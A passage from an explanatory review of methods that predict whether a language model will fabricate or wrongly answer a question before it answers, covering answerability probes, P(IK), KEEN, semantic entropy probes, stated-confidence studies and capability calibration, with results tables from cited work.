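|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the question | "Maria bakes 6 trays of muffins and sells them at $2 each. How much does she raise?" | Asks how many muffins are on a tray |
| Information missing from a supplied passage | "When did the bridge open?", asked about an article that gives only its length and designer | Points out that the article gives no date |
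| Nobody knows | "Did we invent math or discover it?" | Explains that the question is unsettled |
| False premise | "What did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize for?" | Points out that she won two |
| Invented name | "How do I load settings with the npm package dotenv-vault-lite?" | Points out that there is no such package |

The question about maths comes from a test set called SelfAware. The software package comes from a set of impossible programming requests that Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote for *Refusing the Impossible*. (npm is the public registry of JavaScript packages.)

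A careful reader can tell from the prompt alone that a question or passage is missing information. For example, the reader can see that the number of muffins per tray is missing without knowing anything about Maria. But noticing a false premise or an invented name takes knowledge of the world, which a model may lack for the same reasons it can't answer questions about rare entities.

### How the test sets are built

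Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used six test sets, which cover three of the five causes.

| Test set | What is missing | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | Part of the question | Pairs of maths problems, one answerable and one not, that differ by a small edit |
| UMWP | Part of the question | Maths word problems, some of them unanswerable |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Part of the passage | Questions about a single paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer |
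| MuSiQue | Part of the passage | Questions that combine facts from several paragraphs; in the unanswerable version, a similar paragraph replaces one that is needed |
| SelfAware | Human knowledge | Questions that nobody can answer, plus factual questions from other sets |
| KUQ | Human knowledge | Questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and hypothetical events, plus factual questions from other sets |

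### Answerability in the activations

A model may answer an unanswerable question even though its activations distinguish that question from answerable ones. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, which tested three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and an adapted version of Natural Questions. The adapted version paired each unanswerable question with a paragraph from the right article that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

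With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely declined to answer, and their F1 for recognising unanswerable questions was between 6 and 46 out of 100. Slobodkin and colleagues then trained a probe for each model and dataset on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. These probes had an F1 between 75 and 90. Probes on the first layer, where the model hasn't yet used the surrounding words, had an F1 of only 15 to 48.

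These probes used activations at the first generated token, slightly later than a strict pre-generation predictor would. To test whether the model uses the information, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from one model's activations at that step. The model's own F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50 to 31, so the information seems to influence whether it answers.

A much simpler fix, mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable, also raised the models' F1, to between 54 and 92. But it made them somewhat too cautious, lowering their scores on answerable questions by about 8 points on average.

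Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the other two, but still much better than the first-layer probes. In all three datasets, every unanswerable question came with a passage that lacked the answer, so these results don't show whether a probe would detect other kinds of unanswerable question.

### One probe for several causes

Kamiński and colleagues tested this on six open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each model processed about 600 prompts per test set, half of them unanswerable, without generating anything. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, so they can make a prediction before the model answers. But they predict whether a question is answerable, not whether the model will fabricate an answer.

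AUROC here measures how well a probe separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Kamiński and colleagues measured transfer by applying each probe to the other test sets without refitting it.

| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same test set, averaged over sets | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
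| Maths sets and SQuAD 2.0, in either direction | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths sets and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transfer well between test sets that share a cause, but across different causes their results range from excellent to worse than chance. At an AUROC of 0.17, the probe scores the answerable question higher than the unanswerable one in 83% of pairs.

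Part of this variation comes from the choice of layer. Kamiński and colleagues used the layer that worked best on average within the test sets. When they chose it using only four sets, transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 was never below 0.66. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models, and the minimum fell to 0.38. A designer without labelled examples of a new kind of question couldn't tell which layer to use.

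### When the wording gives the label away

The probes scored about 0.995 on SelfAware, but a TF-IDF baseline, which uses only weighted word counts, reached 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. Both sets took their answerable questions from existing collections of factual questions and got their unanswerable ones separately, so a classifier can do well by recognising the style of each source. Words like "directed" and "born" might indicate a factual question, and "will" or "should" an unknowable one. A TF-IDF classifier trained on either set scored about 0.9 on the other, so the same word cues work on both, and KUQ can't serve as an independent check on SelfAware.

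Minimally edited pairs remove most of this shortcut. For example, one problem might have "6 trays of 12 muffins" and its partner "6 trays of muffins". The two share nearly all their words, so a classifier that associates "trays" or "muffins" with unanswerable questions will be wrong about one of them. MuSiQue goes further by using the same question in both versions and changing only one paragraph.

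The TF-IDF baseline failed on these sets, with an AUROC of 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM. The SUM score is probably below 0.5 because pairs of problems were often split between the training and test data, so the classifier had learned to associate the test problem's words with the opposite label. The probes' AUROC was 0.44 to 0.72 higher than the baseline's across the maths and passage sets, so the probes must use more than vocabulary.

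Probes trained on SelfAware may have transferred to SUM at near chance partly because they relied on word cues that SUM doesn't have. Kamiński and colleagues removed from the activations everything that word counts could predict, then trained new probes on what remained. These probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so wording wasn't the only difference between its two kinds of question. But their transfer to SUM rose to between 0.53 and 0.80, and exceeded 0.65 in three of the six models. The original near-chance transfer therefore may not mean that models represent unknowable questions separately from questions with missing information.

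Comparing the directions in which the activations differ was no more conclusive. In all six models, the direction for unknowable questions was further from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other, but the gap disappeared or reversed after a standard rescaling of the activations. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether unknowable questions have a separate representation. Settling this would require pairing unknowable questions with answerable ones in nearly the same words, such as who will win the next World Cup and who won the last one.

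### Conversations that become answerable

Users often give the necessary details over several messages, so a request may become answerable only later in the conversation. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations about maths problems, short programs and descriptions of data, in which the user reveals one detail per message. They labelled each of the 1,661 user messages by whether the model had enough information to answer at that point, and tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

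Probes trained on single questions did not work on these conversations. At the layers where they are normally most accurate, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. They classified the conversation as answerable too soon in 74% to 98% of cases, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93. But a TF-IDF classifier that used only the user's messages reached 0.91, and a message's position in the conversation was enough to reach 0.93. The retrained probes therefore add little to simpler methods.

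### What a gate on the probe achieves

Kamiński and colleagues then used the retrained probes as a gate. The model asked a clarifying question instead of answering whenever the probes estimated at least a 50% chance that the request was still unanswerable. A simulated user replied with one of the details not yet revealed.

In one conversation, Maria's muffin problem begins with "I made 6 trays of them". The estimate is above 99%, so the model asks how many muffins are on a tray. When the user answers 12, the estimate falls to 79%, and the model asks for the price. When the user answers $2, the estimate falls to 35%, and the model answers too early, with $144. In the next message, the user adds that a quarter of the muffins are for charity, and the model corrects its answer to $108.

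The table gives the share of conversations that ended in success. "Recap" means restating all the user's messages before the final answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Recap | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Gate on the probe | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Gate given the true labels | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
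| Gate firing at random, equally often | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The gate did significantly better than plain generation for Granite and Gemma, worse for Qwen and about the same for Ministral. It never beat recap, which needs no probe.

The models' poor use of the clarifications they get seems to be a larger problem than inaccurate prediction. When the gate fired, information was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for random firing. Even perfect labels would have raised success by at most 0.08, and for Qwen the gate would still have done worse than plain generation. Answering early also did little harm, because the models usually corrected the answer once they had the remaining details, as in the muffin conversation.

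On single questions, the gate made the model decline instead of asking for clarification. The share of questions handled correctly rose from 0.32–0.43 to 0.52–0.61. Simply telling the model to abstain when it couldn't answer did better, at 0.58–0.66.

Each probe in this test had been trained only on other kinds of question, and its calibration didn't transfer. For Qwen and Granite, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The probes still usually ranked the questions within a test set better than chance.

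### False premises in ordinary use

Test sets usually contain far more unanswerable questions than real use does. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 real user questions and found false premises in about 13. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%, and it may be higher in fields such as medicine, where users know less about the subject.

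Many systems try to catch false premises by having a language model list a question's assumptions and check each one before answering. Wang and colleagues found that methods which catch the most false premises tend to do worst on ordinary questions, because the checks also reject true assumptions. On simple facts from Wikidata, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false assumptions but accepted only 76% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of false assumptions but accepted only 31% of true ones.

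Suppose a system applies the Wikidata check to 100 questions, each with one premise, and 13 of the premises are false. It will flag about 12 of those 13 questions, but also about 21 of the other 87, so nearly two thirds of its flags will be wrong. At this rate of false premises, Wang and colleagues' best method overall was to ask the model the question directly, although this rarely catches a false premise.

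The risk also depends on how strongly the question takes the claim for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compared five levels of presupposition. Between the weakest and strongest levels, factual accuracy fell from 73% to 16% for GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning, and from 80% to 55% for Qwen 3 8B with reasoning. A predictor that uses only the topic or the entity's frequency would miss this, because the claim is the same at every level.

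Models also differ greatly in how often they fabricate answers to such questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. The other small models in the comparison had rates at least 42 percentage points lower. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

Current models do much better when they have a text to check the question against. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, descriptions of a fictional universe and asked about facts that the text didn't contain. None of the 5,760 answers was a fabrication. The models accepted false premises in questions at most 8.3% of the time. When the texts were close to the longest they could handle, the models began refusing to answer, and refusal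 rates reached 79% to 90%. A predictor of missing information would have prevented no fabrications in this test, but real subjects may be harder because a model can fill gaps in the text from memory.

### Names that refer to nothing

Invented names are an extreme case of low entity frequency. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created over 60,000 of them, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real names and technical terms. They kept only names that never appear in Dolma, the OLMo models' training text, though a few might still exist elsewhere.

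A frequency count would give all of these names the same maximum risk, but models respond to them very differently. Across the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave information about the supposed concept 7% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B 73% of the time. The wording of the question also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an invented technical term as real in 3% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 35% when asked what it meant.

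A model's behaviour on invented names also gives some indication of its behaviour on rare real ones. Jung and Gonen found that, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare names and 0.32 with those for common names. These are correlations between averages, so they don't show that anyone can predict the response to a particular rare name.

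Abstaining doesn't always prevent fabrication, either. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions, 11 contained false claims about related things.

If a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, including some that named invented packages, set contradictory requirements or asked for mathematically impossible algorithms. The models produced ungrounded code or claims in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

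Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. This is the most encouraging result for prediction. Thirty-three of the requests caused failures in at least 16 of the 17 models. Phrasing a request as routine work instead of a question raised the failure rate by 21 percentage points.

How suspicious a request looks is a poor guide. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but went along with 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Models with at least 80 billion parameters failed to recognise 32% of impossible tasks, compared with 84% for those with 7 billion or fewer. For invented packages and features, the failure rate fell only from 88% in the smaller models to 61% in the larger ones.

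Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the public registries, whatever the model's size. A program can do this before the model answers, without a probe or a risk estimate. The check fails once an attacker registers the invented name, because the package then exists.

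## Reading the model's state before it answers

A registry can show whether a software package exists, but no registry lists the facts a language model has learned. The nearest substitute is the model's own activations. Probes on these activations can often distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and researchers have used the same method to predict whether the model will answer an ordinary question correctly.

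### How to build a probe

To build such a probe, researchers start with questions whose answers they know. The model answers each question, and they label it 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then they run the model over the question alone and save the activations at one layer and one token. They usually pick the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last token's activations can reflect the whole question. They fit the probe on most of the questions, use a second group to choose the layer, and compute the AUROC on a third group not used in either step.

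The simplest fit is a difference of means. It averages the activations of the questions the model got wrong and those it got right, and measures how far a new question lies towards the first average:

w = m(wrong) − m(right)

score(h) = w · (h − ½ × (m(wrong) + m(right)))

Here h is the new question's activation vector, m(wrong) and m(right) are the two averages, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

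Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The model got two questions wrong, with activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two right, with activations (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so their difference, w, is (3, −1) and their midpoint is (2.5, 2.5). A new question at (3, 2) scores 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2, so the probe predicts a wrong answer. A new question at (2, 4) scores 3 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 1.5 = −3, so the probe predicts a right answer.

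This score isn't a probability, and the method ignores how widely each number varies within the two groups. A logistic probe addresses both problems. It computes a risk p = σ(w · h + b), where σ is the logistic function and b a constant, and chooses w and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −y × ln(p) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

The label y is 1 for a wrong answer. A risk of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.40 if the answer was wrong and 1.11 if it was right.

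A logistic probe has one weight for each of several thousand numbers, so it can easily fit noise, as Hauff's random predictors did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes some typical precautions. Its probe predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Before fitting the probe, the researchers compressed the activations to the combinations that account for 95% of their variation, and during fitting they penalised large weights. The prompt's length alone also predicted success better than chance, so they removed the part of each activation that length could explain and compared the probe with a predictor that used only length.

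An attention probe also learns which tokens to read. It has a second set of weights, q, which gives each token's activation h(j) a share of the total:

share of token j = exp(q · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(k))

The probe averages the activations, weighted by these shares, then applies the logistic formula. For a three-token question where q · h is 2, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, whereas a plain average would give each token a third.

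### P(IK) and P(True)

Most of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which studied two measures. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it has already written is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the chance that it will answer correctly, so only P(IK) can predict an error before the model answers.

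To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". In the logistic loss this is equivalent to a single label of 20/30, so P(IK) was learning to predict a success rate. They added an output to the model for P(IK) and trained the whole model along with it. P(IK) is not quite a probe, because this training changes the activations it reads.

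The table gives the AUROC for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right. The second version was trained on the first four kinds of question, and neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
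| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

P(IK) was also well calibrated on trivia. On other tasks the trivia-only version was often badly calibrated, and its estimates were mostly too low.

P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt, although it was trained only on bare questions. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. For maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones did, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

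In these results, P(IK) could reflect what this particular model knows or just how hard the question is for any model. To separate these, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, 0.46 versus 0.41 for A and 0.48 versus 0.41 for B. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the individual model, but the gaps are small, and much of what it measures is probably general difficulty.

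### Probes across many tasks

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict hallucination from a language model's activations at the query's last token, leaving the model itself unchanged. They covered 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right 84% of the time on average, with 74% for dialogue, 77% for translation and 96% for converting numbers.

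They labelled each query from a single response, using three automatic scores. A response counted as hallucinated if a classifier found that the source or reference text did not support it and it fell below the median on two other measures of quality. It counted as faithful if it passed all three tests. Responses with mixed scores got no label. These are probably the hardest to predict, so accuracy on all responses would likely be lower. The rule also counts a bad translation as a hallucination, even if the model made nothing up.

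As in the P(IK) experiments, much of the signal was not specific to the model. Ji and colleagues also tried to predict Llama 2's failures from the activations of a different model, Mistral 7B. On question answering, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%, and the largest drop across the four tasks was under 4 points. An open model's activations might therefore be used to predict the failures of a closed model that resembles it.

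### A probe that reads only the entity

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced KEEN, a probe that uses only the model's activations on an entity's name, without the rest of the question. For example, the model is given "This document describes Napoleon", and KEEN takes the activations at the last token of the name from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. It rescales and averages them, then applies a logistic function to predict the share of questions about Napoleon that the model will answer correctly.

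The researchers tested KEEN on 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each. Across six models, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. KEEN predicts average accuracy over several questions, which is easier than predicting the outcome of any one of them.

KEEN also did well on a task closer to fabrication, in which two models wrote short biographies. Its scores had a correlation with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported of 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for the other model. KEEN's advantage over page views depends partly on how the page views are used. In this test, replacing raw page views with a version of their logarithm brought their correlation for Vicuna 13B to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's.

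Unlike page views, KEEN can detect a change in the model. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one at a time. The model's accuracy on questions about the entity rose by 0.16 on average, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. But this training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, and the KEEN score mostly didn't reflect that. For 85 of those entities, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Most of the lost accuracy came back when the researchers let the intermediate activations bypass the model's later layers, so the model still stored the facts but had stopped producing them. A probe on intermediate layers can therefore rate a question as safe because the model has stored the answer, even if the model will answer incorrectly.

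KEEN also gives every question about an entity the same score. It might predict that 55% of what the model writes about Napoleon will be true, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Entity frequency has the same weakness. Some questions, such as how exercise affects mental health, have no entity to score.

### Predicting whether the answers will disagree

All of these probes need graded answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided grading in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning, and trained a probe to predict whether the disagreement would be high or low. The method works with any list of questions, even ones nobody has answered.

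Probes that read the question's last token predicted high disagreement almost as well as probes that read the end of the answer. Part of this success comes from the question format. Scores were very high for Llama 2 7B on the biomedical set BioASQ, even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues think this is because it has many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these can differ in only a few ways, so a probe can do well just by recognising such questions.

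These results show that a probe can predict uncertainty before the model answers, but not that it can predict errors, because Kossen and colleagues used probes that read the end of the answer when they tested for wrong answers. A probe trained on disagreement among sampled answers would also miss errors that the model repeats, as semantic entropy does.

### Training on the error rate

Miftakhova and Zaytsev went back to predicting errors but changed the label. A label from the model's most likely answer can misstate the risk, as the example of the bridge's opening year showed, so they used the share of wrong answers among ten sampled at temperature 1. If seven of the ten are wrong, y in the logistic loss is 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. P(IK) was trained on essentially the same target four years earlier, with 30 samples, although Miftakhova and Zaytsev present their method as new. Their contribution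 is to use this target to train an attention probe while leaving the model unchanged.

The experiments covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In all three datasets, the prompt included a passage with the answer, so the errors come mostly from misreading rather than gaps in the model's memory.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

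| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the answer** | | | |
| Length of question and passage | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, label from one answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, error rate over ten | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| **After the answer** | | | |
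| Entropy of the answer's tokens | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Attention probe, error rate over ten | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The averages don't show the large differences between models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best pre-generation probe reached 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.75 on HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 0.80 on SQuAD but only 0.59 on HotpotQA.

Most of the improvement over the linear probe comes from the attention mechanism, and training on error rates adds two or three points. However, the linear probe is a weak baseline because it averages the activations of every token in the prompt, most of which belong to the passage. A linear probe on the last token, which most other studies use, would have been a stronger baseline. The gain from training on error rates is also somewhat uncertain. On HotpotQA, two of the five models have the same score to two decimal places with both kinds of label, which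 would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained probes.

Giving more weight to the likelier of the ten answers lowered the AUROC slightly. Using the answers' distance in meaning from the reference lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.59, probably because a wrong date or name can be very close in meaning to the right one.

Training on error rates instead of single labels also doesn't suit every task. On MMLU-Pro, where the answer is one of ten letters, it lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.74 to 0.57.

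### How much the answer adds

A pre-generation probe does worse than one that also uses the answer, but the gap depends heavily on the task. The gap averages about 4 AUROC points on SQuAD and 7 on HotpotQA, and is almost zero on Natural Questions, in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results. HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts, so the question alone reveals less about where the model will go wrong.

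The gap was also about a point or less for three of four models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The two kinds of probe have almost the same information here, because a one-word answer is a single token and the model computes that token's probability from the activations at the end of the prompt.

On RAGTruth, a set of long answers written from retrieved documents, the gap was small because neither kind of probe worked well. The pre-generation attention probe had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.67, and its post-generation counterpart did no better overall. This test is the closest to everyday chatbot use, so the higher scores on short answers may not carry over.

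*HARISSA* (2026), which describes a system for small models on local hardware, also reports that activations after the answer predict correctness better than those before it. The gap was smallest on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where a classifier given only the question's text had an AUROC of 0.74. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same kind of classifier reached only 0.53. This suggests that the wording of a reasoning problem indicates its difficulty, while the difficulty of a medical question depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact. Because activations after the answer are more predictive, the system usually lets the model write its short answer and then checks it.

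### Which layers and tokens to read

Researchers broadly agree that the first layers are of little use, but they disagree about which later layer is best. Ji and colleagues found that accuracy rose with depth and was highest in the deepest layers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that the best of five depths varied by model and task, though middle layers were often among the best. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers were best for short answers, while middle layers were more often best for full-sentence answers.

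Kossen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this pattern. The last layers mostly prepare the next token. If the answer is a single name, the next token is part of that name, so the model's uncertainty about it is relevant to whether the answer will be true, but if the answer is a sentence that starts with "The", the next token has little to do with the sentence's truth.

If a middle layer predicts fabrication well enough, the system can stop processing the question there and save some computation. But a designer has to compare layers on held-out questions first, because the best layer for one kind of question can be a poor choice for another, as the answerability probes described earlier show.

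Probes usually read the last token of the prompt. KEEN's results suggest that the last token of the entity's name also contains much of the signal, and an attention probe can combine several tokens.

### How many graded answers a probe needs

No study here establishes a minimum number of training questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained each probe on 6,000 to 8,456 questions. At ten answers per question, that is 60,000 to 85,000 answers to generate and grade. KEEN's training set had about 2,250 entities and 12,000 questions. Slobodkin and colleagues used only 800 questions for their answerability probes, but answerability may be easier to detect than whether a model knows a given fact.

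With a fixed number of graded answers, using more questions is probably better than sampling more answers per question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove a two-part bound on how far a fitted probe can fall short of the best one. The first part comes from noise in the sampled answers and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m × N), for m questions with N answers each. The second comes from having seen only some of the possible questions and depends on m alone. Using 60,000 questions with one answer each, instead of 6,000 with ten each, would leave the first part unchanged and shrink the second.

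If questions are scarce, however, sampling more answers to each one is an easier way to improve prediction. A new question needs a reference answer, which may take an expert's time, while another sample needs only computation. On HotpotQA, going from three samples to ten raised the AUROC by about 2 points for Llama 2 7B and 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

It would be much simpler to ask the model. One can prompt it to reply only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it can answer a question accurately, and use the probabilities of the two words as a score:

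P(YES) = exp(z(Yes)) / (exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No)))

Here z is the number the model computes for each possible next word before turning these numbers into probabilities.

This method usually scores poorly. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64. Ji and colleagues found that Llama 2 almost always responded that it could answer, and showing it examples hardly helped.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) improved on this without labelled questions. They calculated P(YES) at every layer and at several of the last tokens, as if the model had to respond from there, and took a weighted average that they call Internal Confidence. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer and last token, so the final layer gets about 72% of the weight across layers, the one before it 27%,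 and the rest about 1%.

On trivia, science questions and school maths problems, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.61 for plain P(YES) to 0.67 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.56 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the smaller Phi-3, both methods scored 0.60. Calibration improved for the two larger models but got worse for Phi-3.

Internal Confidence is also fast. On the maths problems with Qwen2.5 14B, it took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.67. Eight methods that need a finished answer took between 10 and 181 seconds, and only one had a higher AUROC, at 0.69. Internal Confidence requires access to activations, so it cannot be used on closed models.

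### Stated confidence in closed models

Users of closed models can still ask for a confidence estimate in words or numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better, but newer Claude models were steadily less overconfident and also seemed better at ranking.

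For this experiment, the researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a model could solve the task first and base its confidence estimate on the solution.

In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they gained experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start and earned about nothing. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* favours tests in which a model has to use its confidence to succeed, because a model's reports of its own confidence may be unreliable.

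Getting further into a task didn't reliably improve models' predictions of success either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their confidence after every step of a long software repair. Only four predicted success significantly better at the end than at the start, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Overconfidence persists in more recent open models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing command-line tasks. On two benchmarks, the least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41 points.

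These tasks all involve writing code or operating a computer, so the results may not apply to factual questions. A model can also expect to complete a task and fail without fabricating anything.

### Capability calibration

Most of these studies judge a confidence estimate by whether one answer turned out to be right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an estimate made from the question should instead match the model's expected accuracy, the share of correct answers it would give if it answered many times. They call this capability calibration. It is the same quantity that P(IK) estimates, and equals 1 minus the error probability defined at the start. They measure it with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence s and the expected accuracy μ over N questions:

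capability loss = (1/N) × Σ (s − μ)²

In the earlier example, the model gets a bridge's opening year right 30% of the time. If a probe's confidence is exactly 0.30, its loss against a single answer is 0.49 when that answer is right and 0.09 when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. Its capability loss is 0 because its confidence equals the model's actual rate of right answers. The difference between the two losses always equals the average of μ × (1 − μ), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

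This difference doesn't depend on the predictor. If two predictors use only the question, both losses will rank them in the same order, given enough data. But capability loss is less noisy, and it gives a perfect predictor a score of zero.

Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 answers per question and compared several methods on three open models and seven datasets. The table gives the capability loss on TriviaQA, where lower is better. "Recalibrated" means they replaced each score with a typical success rate for similar scores, using graded training questions.

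| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Yes-or-no self-assessment | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Yes-or-no, recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Linear probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The probe was the best method for Olmo and Qwen on this dataset and on most of the others, and it takes less compute than generating one token. For gpt-oss-20b, the model's stated confidence was usually a better predictor. That model reasons before it replies, so it may have worked out an answer before stating its confidence. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning off.

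Random confidence is a very weak baseline. Predicting the dataset's average accuracy for every question would always give a loss at least 0.083 lower. One probe, for Qwen3 8B on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), did worse than this constant prediction would have, with a loss of 0.157 compared with 0.128 or less.

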